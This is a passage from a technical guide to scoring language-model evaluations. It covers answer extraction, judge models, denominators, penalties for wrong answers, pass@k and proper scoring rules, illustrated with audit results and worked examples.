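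*mu-bench* (2026) checked several of these methods against human judgement. Native speakers of five languages rated 1,847 transcripts as having no error, a minor error or a significant one. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. At the most favourable cut-off between good and bad transcripts, word error rate reached a kappa of 0.33 on raw text, 0.40 after Whisper's normalisation and 0.67 after normalisation by a language model. A judge model that rated whole utterances reached 0.76 on raw text and 0.78 on normalised text. The language model did well as a normaliser only when it was given the reference, and without the reference, agreement was worse than on raw text. A normaliser given the reference could also rewrite a real mistake into the right answer, so it needs the same checks as a judge.

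### What the extractor does to a score

With language models, the extractor usually matters more than the normaliser, because a correct answer that the extractor misses gets no marks. RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, comes with three marking rules and doesn't name one as official. Exact match requires the reply to be only the correct answer, and prefix match requires the reply to begin with it. The third rule uses a regular expression, a text-search pattern, to find a letter. Berriche and colleagues applied all three rules to the same stored replies.

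| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| Foundation-Sec | 79.1% | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 61.3% | 85.8% | 85.1% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged often gives the right letter and then adds more text, so exact match marks the answer wrong. RedSage-Qwen3, which comes from the same team as the benchmark, scores 68 points below Foundation-Sec under exact match but 7 points above it under prefix match. For five of the ten models in the audit, the choice of rule changed the score by less than two points, so testing the extractor on only one of those five would have missed the problem.

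GPT-OSS's 25.5% is about what random letters would earn on a four-option test, so the more lenient rule probably extracted letters that weren't answers. The same model averaged about 85% with new replies generated under the audit's common harness, a score no extractor could have recovered from the original replies.

A lenient extractor can also take the wrong text. On SECURE, another benchmark in the audit, Primus-Merged often began by repeating the list of options. The extractor took the first letter it found, which was the A at the top of that list. Verma found the same kind of error in arithmetic by marking one set of replies to GSM8K's 1,319 problems with three extractors. Taking the last number in the reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases and equals signs gave 54.6%, because it often picked up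 a number from the middle of the working.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) is the most complete study of a single extraction failure, which the researchers found in their own software. They tested five small open-weight models on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. The models averaged 79.6% with four prompts that didn't ask for reasoning, but only 14.2% with a fifth that asked them to think step by step and give the answer's letter on the last line. With that prompt, all five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

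The marking rule accepted a reply only if it, or its last line, began with the correct letter. The models had opened with words such as "Let" or "Looking" and put the letter inside a final sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee then tried two repairs on the same replies:

| How the answer was found | Average score |
|---|---|
| First letter of the reply or of its last line | 14.2% |
| Search for phrases such as "the correct answer is" | 75.5% |
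| Add "Final answer:" to the reply and make the model choose A, B, C or D | 80.8% |

The phrase search only cleans up what the model has already written. The other repair runs the model again and always produces a letter, even if the reasoning broke off before reaching a conclusion. Its score therefore measures a two-step procedure and can include lucky guesses. The choice of repair mattered most for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the phrase search and 89.6% with the extra step. Some of its replies repeated themselves or hit the length limit, which interfered with the search.

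Extraction can also change which model comes first. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, used their evaluation library, AuditKIT, to test three models on labelling 100 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Without extraction, Llama-3.1-8B led with 93%, followed by Qwen2.5-14B with 90% and Llama-2-13b with 58%. After a regular expression extracted the labels, Qwen led with 96%, Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 93% and Llama-2-13b rose to 91%. The three final scores don't differ significantly, so the new order is no more reliable than the old one. But the test does show that most of Llama-2-13b's initial deficit came from how it wrote its labels.

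### Judge models as extractors and markers

A judge model can handle wording that no fixed rule anticipates. In the cybersecurity audit's common harness, GPT-5.4 received the question, the correct answer and the reply. Its instructions were to copy the answer the reply settled on, ignore letters that appeared only in discussion of other options, and avoid correcting or improving anything. It then marked the answer correct or incorrect and gave a one-sentence reason.

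One of Llama-3.3's replies shows why those instructions matter. The task was to name the type of weakness behind a software flaw. The reply first called the flaw a classic example of the right type, then proposed two other types without settling on one. The judge recorded no answer and marked the reply wrong. A rule that searched for the right code anywhere in the text would have marked it correct.

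A judge needs checking against human marks before anyone relies on it. Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because if a model gets 90% of questions right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the human markers 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0.

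The choice of replies to check matters as much as the statistic. Berriche and colleagues first drew 80 judge decisions at random across the benchmarks, and human checkers agreed with all of them. That result is still consistent with an error rate of nearly 5%, and most of the sampled decisions were easy. The team then drew 120 decisions from two difficult groups: replies in which the judge had found no answer, and replies on which the judge and a regular expression disagreed. Two people marked these independently, with a kappa of 0.93 between them, and settled their differences. The judge was right on 113 of the 120, or 94.2%. In the other seven, it either credited answers the model hadn't committed to or missed answers that stray text had obscured.

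The human marks should give two error rates, because they affect a score differently. Let a be the model's true accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

reported accuracy = a · t + (1 − a) · f

If a judge accepts 98% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a model that is truly 80% accurate scores 79.4%, and one that is 40% accurate scores 42.2%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 37, but the order stays the same. The order can change if the judge accepts more wrong answers from one model than from another, for instance because one writes more confidently. The human-marked sample should therefore contain replies from every model in the comparison.

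Changing the judge had little effect in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked 437,508 stored replies from nine models and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4 had also judged its own replies, and scored them only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet did. GPT-OSS, another OpenAI model, scored 0.20 points higher with GPT-5.4 as the judge, while Gemma-4, Qwen3.6 and Llama-3.3 each scored about 0.2 points lower. If these differences reflect favouritism, it is far too small to matter here. The largest disagreement was on a set of true-or-false questions, because the judge's instructions described the answers as letters. The team found and corrected those verdicts before computing the scores.

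Replacing a regular expression with a judge made more difference than replacing one judge with another. On the same new replies, the rankings from a regular expression and from GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.99 on one benchmark, but only 0.27 on SecEval and 0.20 on the MMLU computer security questions. (The MMLU set is small and the models' scores were close, so part of that reshuffling is probably chance.)

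These results come from questions with short, definite answers, and judges probably agree less when the answer is a paragraph. Arora and colleagues give an example from 100 questions about a company's financial report. A rule that compared the first number in each reply with the first number in the reference marked 38% and 41% of two models' replies correct, while a judge model marked 83% and 87% correct. The rule rejects correct replies when units differ, as with "$26.97 billion" and "26,974 million", but the judge may also have accepted wrong replies. Only human marking could show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

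### Choosing among several outputs

In a majority vote, the evaluator samples several replies to each question and marks the most common answer. In best-of-n, the evaluator also samples several replies, but a selector, such as a second model or a set of tests, picks one of them. In a refinement loop, the model receives feedback on its reply and tries again.

All three differ from simply averaging repeated runs. Suppose a test consists of yes-or-no questions. On half of them a model has an 80% chance of giving the right answer each time, and on the other half a 40% chance. With five replies per question, the expected scores are:

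| Procedure | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average of the five replies | 60% |
| Majority vote | 63% |
| Best of five with a selector that always recognises a right answer | 96% |

The average estimates how often a single reply is right, which is what most people mean by the model's accuracy. The vote raises accuracy from 80% to 94% on the questions the model usually gets right, and lowers it from 40% to 32% on those it usually gets wrong. The last figure is due almost entirely to the selector. A model that answered yes-or-no questions at random would get 97% in the same way, because five random replies nearly always include the right one.

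The score therefore describes a system that someone could deploy, at roughly five times the cost, only if the selector uses information a user would have, such as the program's error messages. A selector that uses the answer key doesn't meet this condition, though some benchmarks deliberately report the resulting score as pass@k, which belongs with the scoring rules. The same condition applies to refinement loops. On a four-option test, telling a model that its guess was wrong and letting it choose again raises the score of pure guessing from 25% to 50%.

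Voting also needs a rule for unreadable replies. AuditKIT's report on repeated agent runs takes the majority result among runs with a clear outcome and treats a tie as unknown. Under that rule, a case with one success and four unclear runs counts as a success. Arora and colleagues' library also reports both the success rate over all cases and the rate over decided cases, so readers can see how many cases had no verdict.

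### Unreadable answers and the denominator

Some benchmarks define accuracy as the number of right answers divided by the number of replies with a readable answer, while others divide by the total number of questions.

CTI-Bench includes 1,000 descriptions of software flaws, and the model has to give the code for the underlying type of weakness. Gemma-4's replies were mostly useless. Some repeated one number over and over, and others were empty. The extractor found a code in only two of the 1,000 replies, and both were right. The benchmark's rule drops unreadable replies, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Over all the questions, it scored 0.2%. When it answered again under the common harness, it scored 70.9%.

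Among the ten models in the audit, Gemma-4 ranks first under the benchmark's rule, with 100%, last when unreadable replies count as wrong, with 0.2%, and fifth under the repaired pipeline. The 0.2% correctly describes what the original set-up produced, but it is a worse guide to the model's ability than the 100%. Primus-Nemotron had a similar result on one of SECURE's tasks, scoring 100% over readable replies, 9.4% over all replies and 94.1% after the repair. Counting unreadable replies as wrong is still the safer rule, because a score of 0.2% or 9.4% prompts someone to look for a fault, while a score of 100% may be reported without a check.

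The two figures have a simple relation:

accuracy over all questions = accuracy over readable replies × share of replies that are readable

A reader who has either figure and the invalid-answer rate can work out the other figure. The counts also limit what the score could have been if every reply had been readable. The lowest possible score is c/n, if all the unreadable replies hid wrong answers, and the highest is (c + n − v)/n, if they all hid right ones. In the GPQA example of 152 right answers and six unreadable replies out of 198, the range is 76.8% to 79.8%, so the unreadable replies hardly matter. For Gemma-4, the range is 0.2% to 100%, so the run contains practically no information about the model's ability.

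Unreadable replies, like crashed agent runs, are rarely a random sample, so dropping them may leave an easier set of questions. Dropping them also creates a bad incentive, because a developer could raise a model's score by training it to give no readable answer when it is unsure.

Some measures have no obvious value for a missing answer. In AthenaBench, models rate the severity of software flaws, and their average deviation d from the official rating is converted to a score of 1 − d/7.7, with a minimum of zero. The benchmark's code leaves unreadable replies out of the average. Berriche and colleagues counted each one as the maximum deviation of 10, and scores fell by up to 85.4 points. The size of the fall depends partly on that choice. If half of a model's replies are readable and miss by 1 on average, the model scores 87% on the readable replies alone. Its score drops to 43.5% if the unreadable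 replies get no credit, and to 28.6% if each counts as a deviation of 10.

Mixed denominators can also distort comparisons between tasks. Gemma-4 scored 100% on the weakness task but 9.5% on SecEval, which counts every question. Under the repaired pipeline, it scored higher on SecEval (78.3%) than on the weakness task (70.9%).

Here too, the evaluator's failures need to be treated separately from the model's. The audit's harness would have excluded any question on which the judge failed from both the numerator and the denominator, though no such failure occurred. It counted an empty reply from the model as a wrong answer and kept the question in the denominator.

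### Should a format failure count as an error?

The argument for counting a format failure as an error is that a program expecting a single letter can't use an essay, and a clear instruction about format is part of the task. Strict marking also takes little effort, is repeatable, and avoids the credit that lenient extractors give for answers matched by luck.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) defends this position by comparing languages. The study told 15 open-weight models, in English or Korean, to put the final answer in a box command. Extraction failed for 97.99% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies and 13.33% of its English ones. Because the instruction was the same in both languages, the study attributes at least part of the difference to the model's weaker command of Korean. It originally counted these failures as wrong answers.

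The argument against marking misformatted answers wrong is that most benchmarks are meant to measure something other than formatting. Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks in their audit treats format as part of what it tests. If a model answers a chemistry question correctly but puts the answer in the wrong place, marking it wrong understates the model's knowledge of chemistry. The evaluator may also be at fault, as when CyberMetric's "ANSWER: X" prompt led one model to copy out the X.

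The Korean results also support this side. The 97.99% is the share of replies without a box, and many of those replies contained an answer in another form. When the researchers improved their Korean extraction rules, Gemma-3-4B's failure rate dropped to 1.14%. They then read 160 of the remaining failures across the models, and only two contained a valid answer. The rest had irrelevant explanations, repeated options or no answer. The new marks changed Gemma-3-4B's score greatly but left the overall ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.99 with the old one.

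Evaluators can resolve much of the disagreement by separating badly formatted answers from missing ones. A reply that never settles on an answer should count as wrong under either view, provided the model had enough room to finish. In a test of knowledge or reasoning, a correct answer should earn the mark if a person could read it without guessing. Strict marking is appropriate when another program has to read the reply. The evaluator should then use the same prompt and output controls as that program would, because many services can force a reply into a given format.

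### What to store and publish

The raw outputs are the most important thing to keep. Karmakar and Chatterjee could trace a fall of 65 points to their marking rule because they had kept every reply. Arora and colleagues hadn't kept the marks for individual sentences in their film-review test, so they couldn't run the paired comparison that would have suited it. Outputs should be stored complete and unedited, with any reasoning text and the reason each reply stopped.

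A published score should come with:

- **The raw and processed scores side by side**, such as the word error rate before and after normalisation.
- **The invalid-answer rate for each model**, broken down by cause, with a statement of which invalid replies stayed in the denominator.
- **The extractor or normaliser as runnable code.** Verma recommends also stating how it treats commas, signs, units and percentages, and what it does when a reply contains several possible answers.
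- **The judge's exact version, prompt and settings**, if there is one, and its error rates against human marks.
- **The number of replies behind each answer**, and the rule that chose among them.

A reader can largely ignore the extractor when the raw and processed scores are close, but needs to look at the replies when the gap is large. On CTI-Bench's severity task, one extractor accepted a rating only on the last line, and another took the last rating anywhere in the reply. They never disagreed on GPT-5.4's replies, but they disagreed on 96.5% of the 513 Primus-Merged replies in which at least one of them found a rating. In one of these, the model gave the correct rating and then continued with unrelated text about a course unit, so the last-line extractor found no answer while the other extracted the correct rating.

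## Choosing the scoring rule

Once the harness has marked every reply, a scoring rule turns the marks into points. Different rules can pick different winners from the same marks. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 2 | 34 | 2 |
| Model B | 55 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
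| Model C | 52 | 26 | 17 | 5 |

Model A scores highest on plain accuracy, with 62%. If a partly right answer earns half a mark, Model C leads with 65 points, against 63 for A and 57.5 for B. If each wrong answer loses a mark, Model B leads with 45, against 35 for C and 28 for A. Each rule is valid under a different judgement of what a wrong, partial or missing answer is worth to the user. An evaluator who publishes the counts of right, partly right, wrong and missing answers lets readers apply another rule without running the models again.

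### Correcting accuracy for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, part of a model's accuracy is luck. Suppose a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives

corrected accuracy = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing lowers a score of 77% on GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, to 69%, and a score of 25% to zero. Yi-34B-Chat's badly formatted answers, which scored 15%, drop to −13%. If the model answers every question, the correction is equivalent to deducting 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer, where k is the number of options. With four options, the deduction is a third of a mark.

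The correction for guessing assumes that a model either can identify the right answer or picks at random from all the options. A model that can only rule out two of the four options on every question, and picks at random between the other two, gets a corrected score of 33% on average. The correction can't change the order of models on a single test, because it shifts and rescales all their scores in the same way. It matters when averaging scores from tests with different numbers of options.

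### Partial credit, sets and aliases

Some questions have several correct options. Suppose the key is A, C and D, and B is the only wrong option:

| Model's answer | Exact set match | Options in both answer and key, divided by options in either | Share of right options chosen, minus share of wrong options chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Exact matching gives no credit to a model that chooses two of the three right options. The overlap rule gives that model some credit, but it gives even more to a model that chooses every option. Subtracting the wrong choices removes that advantage.

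SecEval, one of the benchmarks in the cybersecurity audit, uses exact set matching. Its general instructions are to give all the correct answers, but some questions are worded as if there were only one. Berriche and colleagues found that eight models gave a single letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 questions with several right answers. All of those replies scored zero, even when the letter was one of the right ones. Partial credit would recover some of the lost marks without fixing the unclear wording that caused the problem.

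GDP.pdf tests models on long professional documents. Its 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total, or about 13 each, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%. A model that met each criterion independently 92% of the time would pass a 13-criterion task about a third of the time, so a score of 33% may come from a model that gets most details right. If failures cluster in a few hard tasks, a model with that score meets fewer than 92% of the criteria. The strict rule suits documents that someone will use without checking, but the share of criteria met is more informative for drafts that an expert will correct.

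A scoring rule can also combine partial credit with all-or-nothing scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes such a rule for AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows. A model earns credit for the share of a task's objectives it completes, but scores zero on the task if it does something it had to avoid.

Names cause a related problem because security researchers often have several for one group of hackers, such as APT28 and Fancy Bear. CTI-Bench asks models to name the group behind an attack. Its strict rule requires the exact name, while its lenient rule also accepts aliases and related groups. AthenaBench has a similar task and strictly marks each answer right or wrong. Across the ten models in the audit, scores under these rules differed by a median of 33.5 percentage points and by as much as 70. The rules account for much of this, but the two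 benchmarks also ask different questions. Their rankings of the models agreed only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.24.

Accepting an alias corrects a marking error, because the model named the right group. A related group is a different answer, so the evaluator has to decide whether it earns partial credit. Evaluators should therefore list the accepted aliases in the answer key and report any credit for related groups separately.

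### One try, any try or every try

Let p be the chance that a model solves a task on one try, and suppose the tries are independent. Over k tries,

chance of at least one success (pass@k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time (pass^k) = p^k

With p = 0.5 and five tries, these are 97% and 3%. But p differs from task to task, and the average p isn't enough to work out either figure:

| | One try | Any of five | All five |
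|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| Model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The evaluator has to apply each formula to every task separately and then average the results, because putting the average p into the formulas overstates pass@k and understates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

Estimating p from a few runs causes a further error. If a model solved a task in 3 of 10 runs, putting p = 0.3 into the formula gives a pass@5 of 83%. On average, this method gives too low a figure. The usual remedy is to compute the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain at least one success:

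pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where n is the number of runs, c the number of successes and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k runs from n. In the example this gives 92%.

Like best-of-n, pass@k matches a user's experience only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. Pass^k suits work that has to succeed every time. Artificial Analysis scores most of its tests on a single try, averaging the results if it repeats the test, but uses pass^5 for a data analysis test.

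### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Under right-or-wrong marking, declining to answer scores zero, while an answer with a probability p of being right scores p marks on average. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and it raises the score on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to hallucinate, which means stating plausible falsehoods with confidence. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

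A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L marks, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p)L. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the evaluator sets L = t/(1 − t). Answering then beats declining when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
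|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The preprint's penalty of 2 at 75% is an error. The correction for guessing fits the same formula. Its penalty of 1/(k − 1) corresponds to t = 1/k, so a blind guess scores zero on average. An evaluator can also give t marks for declining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which creates the same incentives and ranks models in the same order.

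Kalai and colleagues show how much this matters with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The model with the higher accuracy made almost four times as many errors as the other. A penalty of 0.08 marks per error would cancel its lead. With a penalty of a full mark, both models would score below zero, so a program that declined to answer every question would beat them.

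### Telling the model the rule

A model can't weigh the risk of a wrong answer sensibly if it isn't told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the prompt. Some human exams have long done this, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. When the prompt told both OpenAI models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had been less accurate in the first test because it declined to answer some questions.

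Kalai and colleagues also tested whether different rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows scores before and after adding this step.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule in the prompt | Right minus wrong, rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 46 → 55 |
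| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 14 → 17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a method that removes many errors. The penalty explains most of the reversal, because right answers minus wrong answers also rose for all four models when the prompt didn't mention the rule. With an open rubric and no penalty, the method picked the better of the two answers and never declined, and accuracy rose slightly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models were very overconfident, since without the extra step they scored below zero even though the prompt stated the penalty.

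Kalai and colleagues surveyed how common right-or-wrong marking is in ten benchmarks from four influential sources: HELM's main leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, grades chat replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower (3 or 4) than a fair reply that contains hallucinations (5 or 6). The survey dates from June 2025 and covers benchmarks chosen for their influence, so it doesn't give a rate for benchmarks in general. HELM also includes tests outside its main leaderboard in which declining to answer is often correct.

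*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to training. People who compare replies for training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so new scoring rules for benchmarks would leave part of the incentive in place.

The proof establishes the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the scoring rule, but not how much of models' guessing comes from benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that leaves the rule unstated is closer to ordinary use. They also acknowledge that marking each reply as right, wrong or declined has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

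The case for penalties holds at any level of model ability. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out that no model can reach 100% accuracy on real-world questions, because some have no available answer.

### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a benchmark of factual knowledge with a penalty for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the size of the penalty. A judge model sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and declined. The main figures are

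net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (partly right + wrong + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's misses that were wrong answers. It leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of the model's answers were wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives results for a harder version from October 2026, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Of the older results below, those for Claude Fable 5.1 come from Artificial Analysis, and those for the last three models come from Kili Technology's *Kimi K3's Benchmarks and Hallucinations*.

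| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Kimi K3 | v1 | 46% | 28% | 51% | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | v1 | 33% | 27% | 39% | 6 |
| Command A+ | v1 | 9% | 13% | 14% | −4 |

(The shares of wrong answers, the rates for the two Claude models and the net score for Command A+ are calculated from the other figures. Rounding could shift the two Claude rates by up to six points.)

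Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score on the new version, but its hallucination rate is also high. Out of 100 questions, it doesn't answer 21 correctly, and it gives wrong answers to about 12 of those when it could have declined. Command A+ has a far lower hallucination rate, but it gives more wrong answers than right ones, so a definite answer from Command A+ is less likely to be correct than one from Claude Fable 5.2.

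The rate can also rise when the number of errors barely changes. Between Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 it rose by 12 points, while wrong answers went from about 27% to 28% of all questions. Kimi K3 got 13 more questions in every 100 right, so its wrong answers were divided by a smaller number of misses. The net score improved because it gives right and wrong answers equal weight, and right answers increased much more than wrong ones. Kili Technology mistakenly attributes the improvement to the formula rewarding accuracy more than it penalises hallucination.

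Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at high have the lowest rates on the new version, at 4% each, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%. In September the lowest rate was 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a rate this low by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few, so the rate is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it.

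The net score had a similar weakness at launch. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the penalty could be halved. The problem is less pressing now that the leading models score far above zero.

### Scoring stated probabilities

An evaluator can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and score that number. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really believes. Let p be that belief, q the stated probability, and y equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. The Brier score is (q − y)², and lower is better. Its expected value is

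p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. The logarithmic score is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Its expected value is smallest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which again means q = p.

Using the plain distance between q and y looks just as reasonable, but it isn't proper. For a model that is 70% sure, the expected penalties are:

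| Stated probability | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If the penalty is the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a model does best by claiming to be certain. The two proper rules, Brier and logarithmic, differ mainly in how they treat confident errors. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while a single wrong answer given at 100% makes the logarithmic penalty infinite. The logarithmic rule suits uses in which false certainty is disastrous, though a few confident errors can dominate the average penalty.

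Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues explain why calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has zero calibration error, while one that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the highest possible error. The Brier score has the same limitation when it scores only the model's confidence in its own answers, so it needs to appear alongside accuracy.

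### Choosing what to predict

The choice of target can matter more than the formula. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* gives the example of using facts about a social media message's author to predict how often people will re-post it. If the target is whether the message gets at least ten re-posts, a model can reach nearly 100% accuracy. If the target is the number of re-posts, the same kind of model with the same data has an R² of about 35%, meaning its predictions account for about 35% of the variation in the count.

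The yes-or-no version looks easy because few messages reach ten re-posts. If 1% of them do, a program that always answers "no" is 99% accurate without having learned anything. The correction for guessing can be adapted to reveal this:

improvement over the most common answer = (a − b) / (1 − b)

where b is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. A model with 99.2% accuracy then scores 20%. A claim that re-posts are predictable needs support from this figure or from the count, because the raw accuracy mostly shows that popular messages are rare.

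### Averages and weights

Many leaderboards combine several tests into one score, and the weights can determine which model ranks first. Suppose Model A scores 80% on coding and 50% on knowledge, while Model B scores 65% and 64%. With equal weights, A leads by half a point, but B leads if coding has less than about 48% of the weight.

The correction for guessing can reverse an average too:

| | True-or-false test | Ten-option test | Plain average | Corrected average |
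|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 58% |
| Model B | 70% | 72% | 71% | 54% |

Correcting for guessing increases model A's lead on the true-or-false test from 10 points to 20, because blind guessing gets about half the answers right. Model B's lead on the ten-option test grows only from 12 points to 13, because guessing there gets about a tenth right.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely quoted weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the index, and each test counts for 5% to 15%. AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%, produces Elo ratings based on pairwise comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts a rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a 200-point lead adds 1.5 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that effect without changing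 the test's stated weight.

The index counts AA-Omniscience in two parts, with published weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Under these weights, a model can lose points by answering one more question correctly. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined out of 100, close to Claude Fable 5.2's figures, gets 7.9 points for accuracy and 2.14 for its hallucination rate, or 10.04 in all. If it then answers one of the nine declined questions correctly, its accuracy points rise to 8.0, but its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20, which reduces that part to 2.0 and the total to 10.00. The net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, would rise from 67 to 68.

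Adding tests doesn't necessarily make an average more informative. In the cybersecurity audit, a single underlying dimension accounted for 95.25% of the variation in scores across 23 tasks and ten models. Berriche and colleagues conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along the same dimension, so an average of all 23 largely counts the same thing many times. Some of that pattern is expected with such a wide range of models.

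An index also can't show progress over time if its contents change. The highest score on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index was 50, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder. The new version had harder tests, so the lower score doesn't mean that models had become worse.

### Matching the rule to the use

Artificial Analysis (2025) distinguishes factual questions, where a model should never make up an answer, from work such as writing new code, where an attempt that may fail can still be useful. Extending that distinction gives the following choices:

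| Use of the score | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| Answering factual questions that users won't check | Right answers minus a penalty for errors |
| Writing code that the user's own tests will check | Success on one try, or pass@k if the user will run k attempts |
| Repeating a job without supervision | Pass^k, with no credit for a run that does damage |
| Finding every item on a list | Partial credit, with a deduction for false items |
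| Supplying probabilities for someone else's decision | Brier or logarithmic score, alongside accuracy |
| Predicting rare events | Improvement over the most common answer, or the underlying count |
| Averaging multiple-choice tests with different numbers of options | Accuracy corrected for guessing |

The penalty for a wrong answer should reflect how much harm it does in actual use compared with the benefit of a right one. If a right answer saves a clerk ten minutes and a wrong one wastes ninety, an error should lose nine marks for every mark a right answer earns, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If this ratio varies between users, the evaluator can report the penalty at which the ranking changes. In the example at the start of this section, Model A is ahead of Model B only while the penalty is below about 0.3 marks. At that penalty, a model should answer whenever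 it is more than 23% sure, so A is the better choice only for users who will accept answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

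## Fixing the choices before the run

Most parts of an evaluation, including the prompt, the extractor and the scoring rule, have several reasonable options. An evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the scores can pick the combination that scores highest. The published figure then tends to be too high, even if every option was defensible and nobody meant to mislead. Evaluators can prevent this by pre-registering the evaluation, which means filing a dated, unalterable record of the plan before seeing any results.

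### How much choosing the best inflates a score

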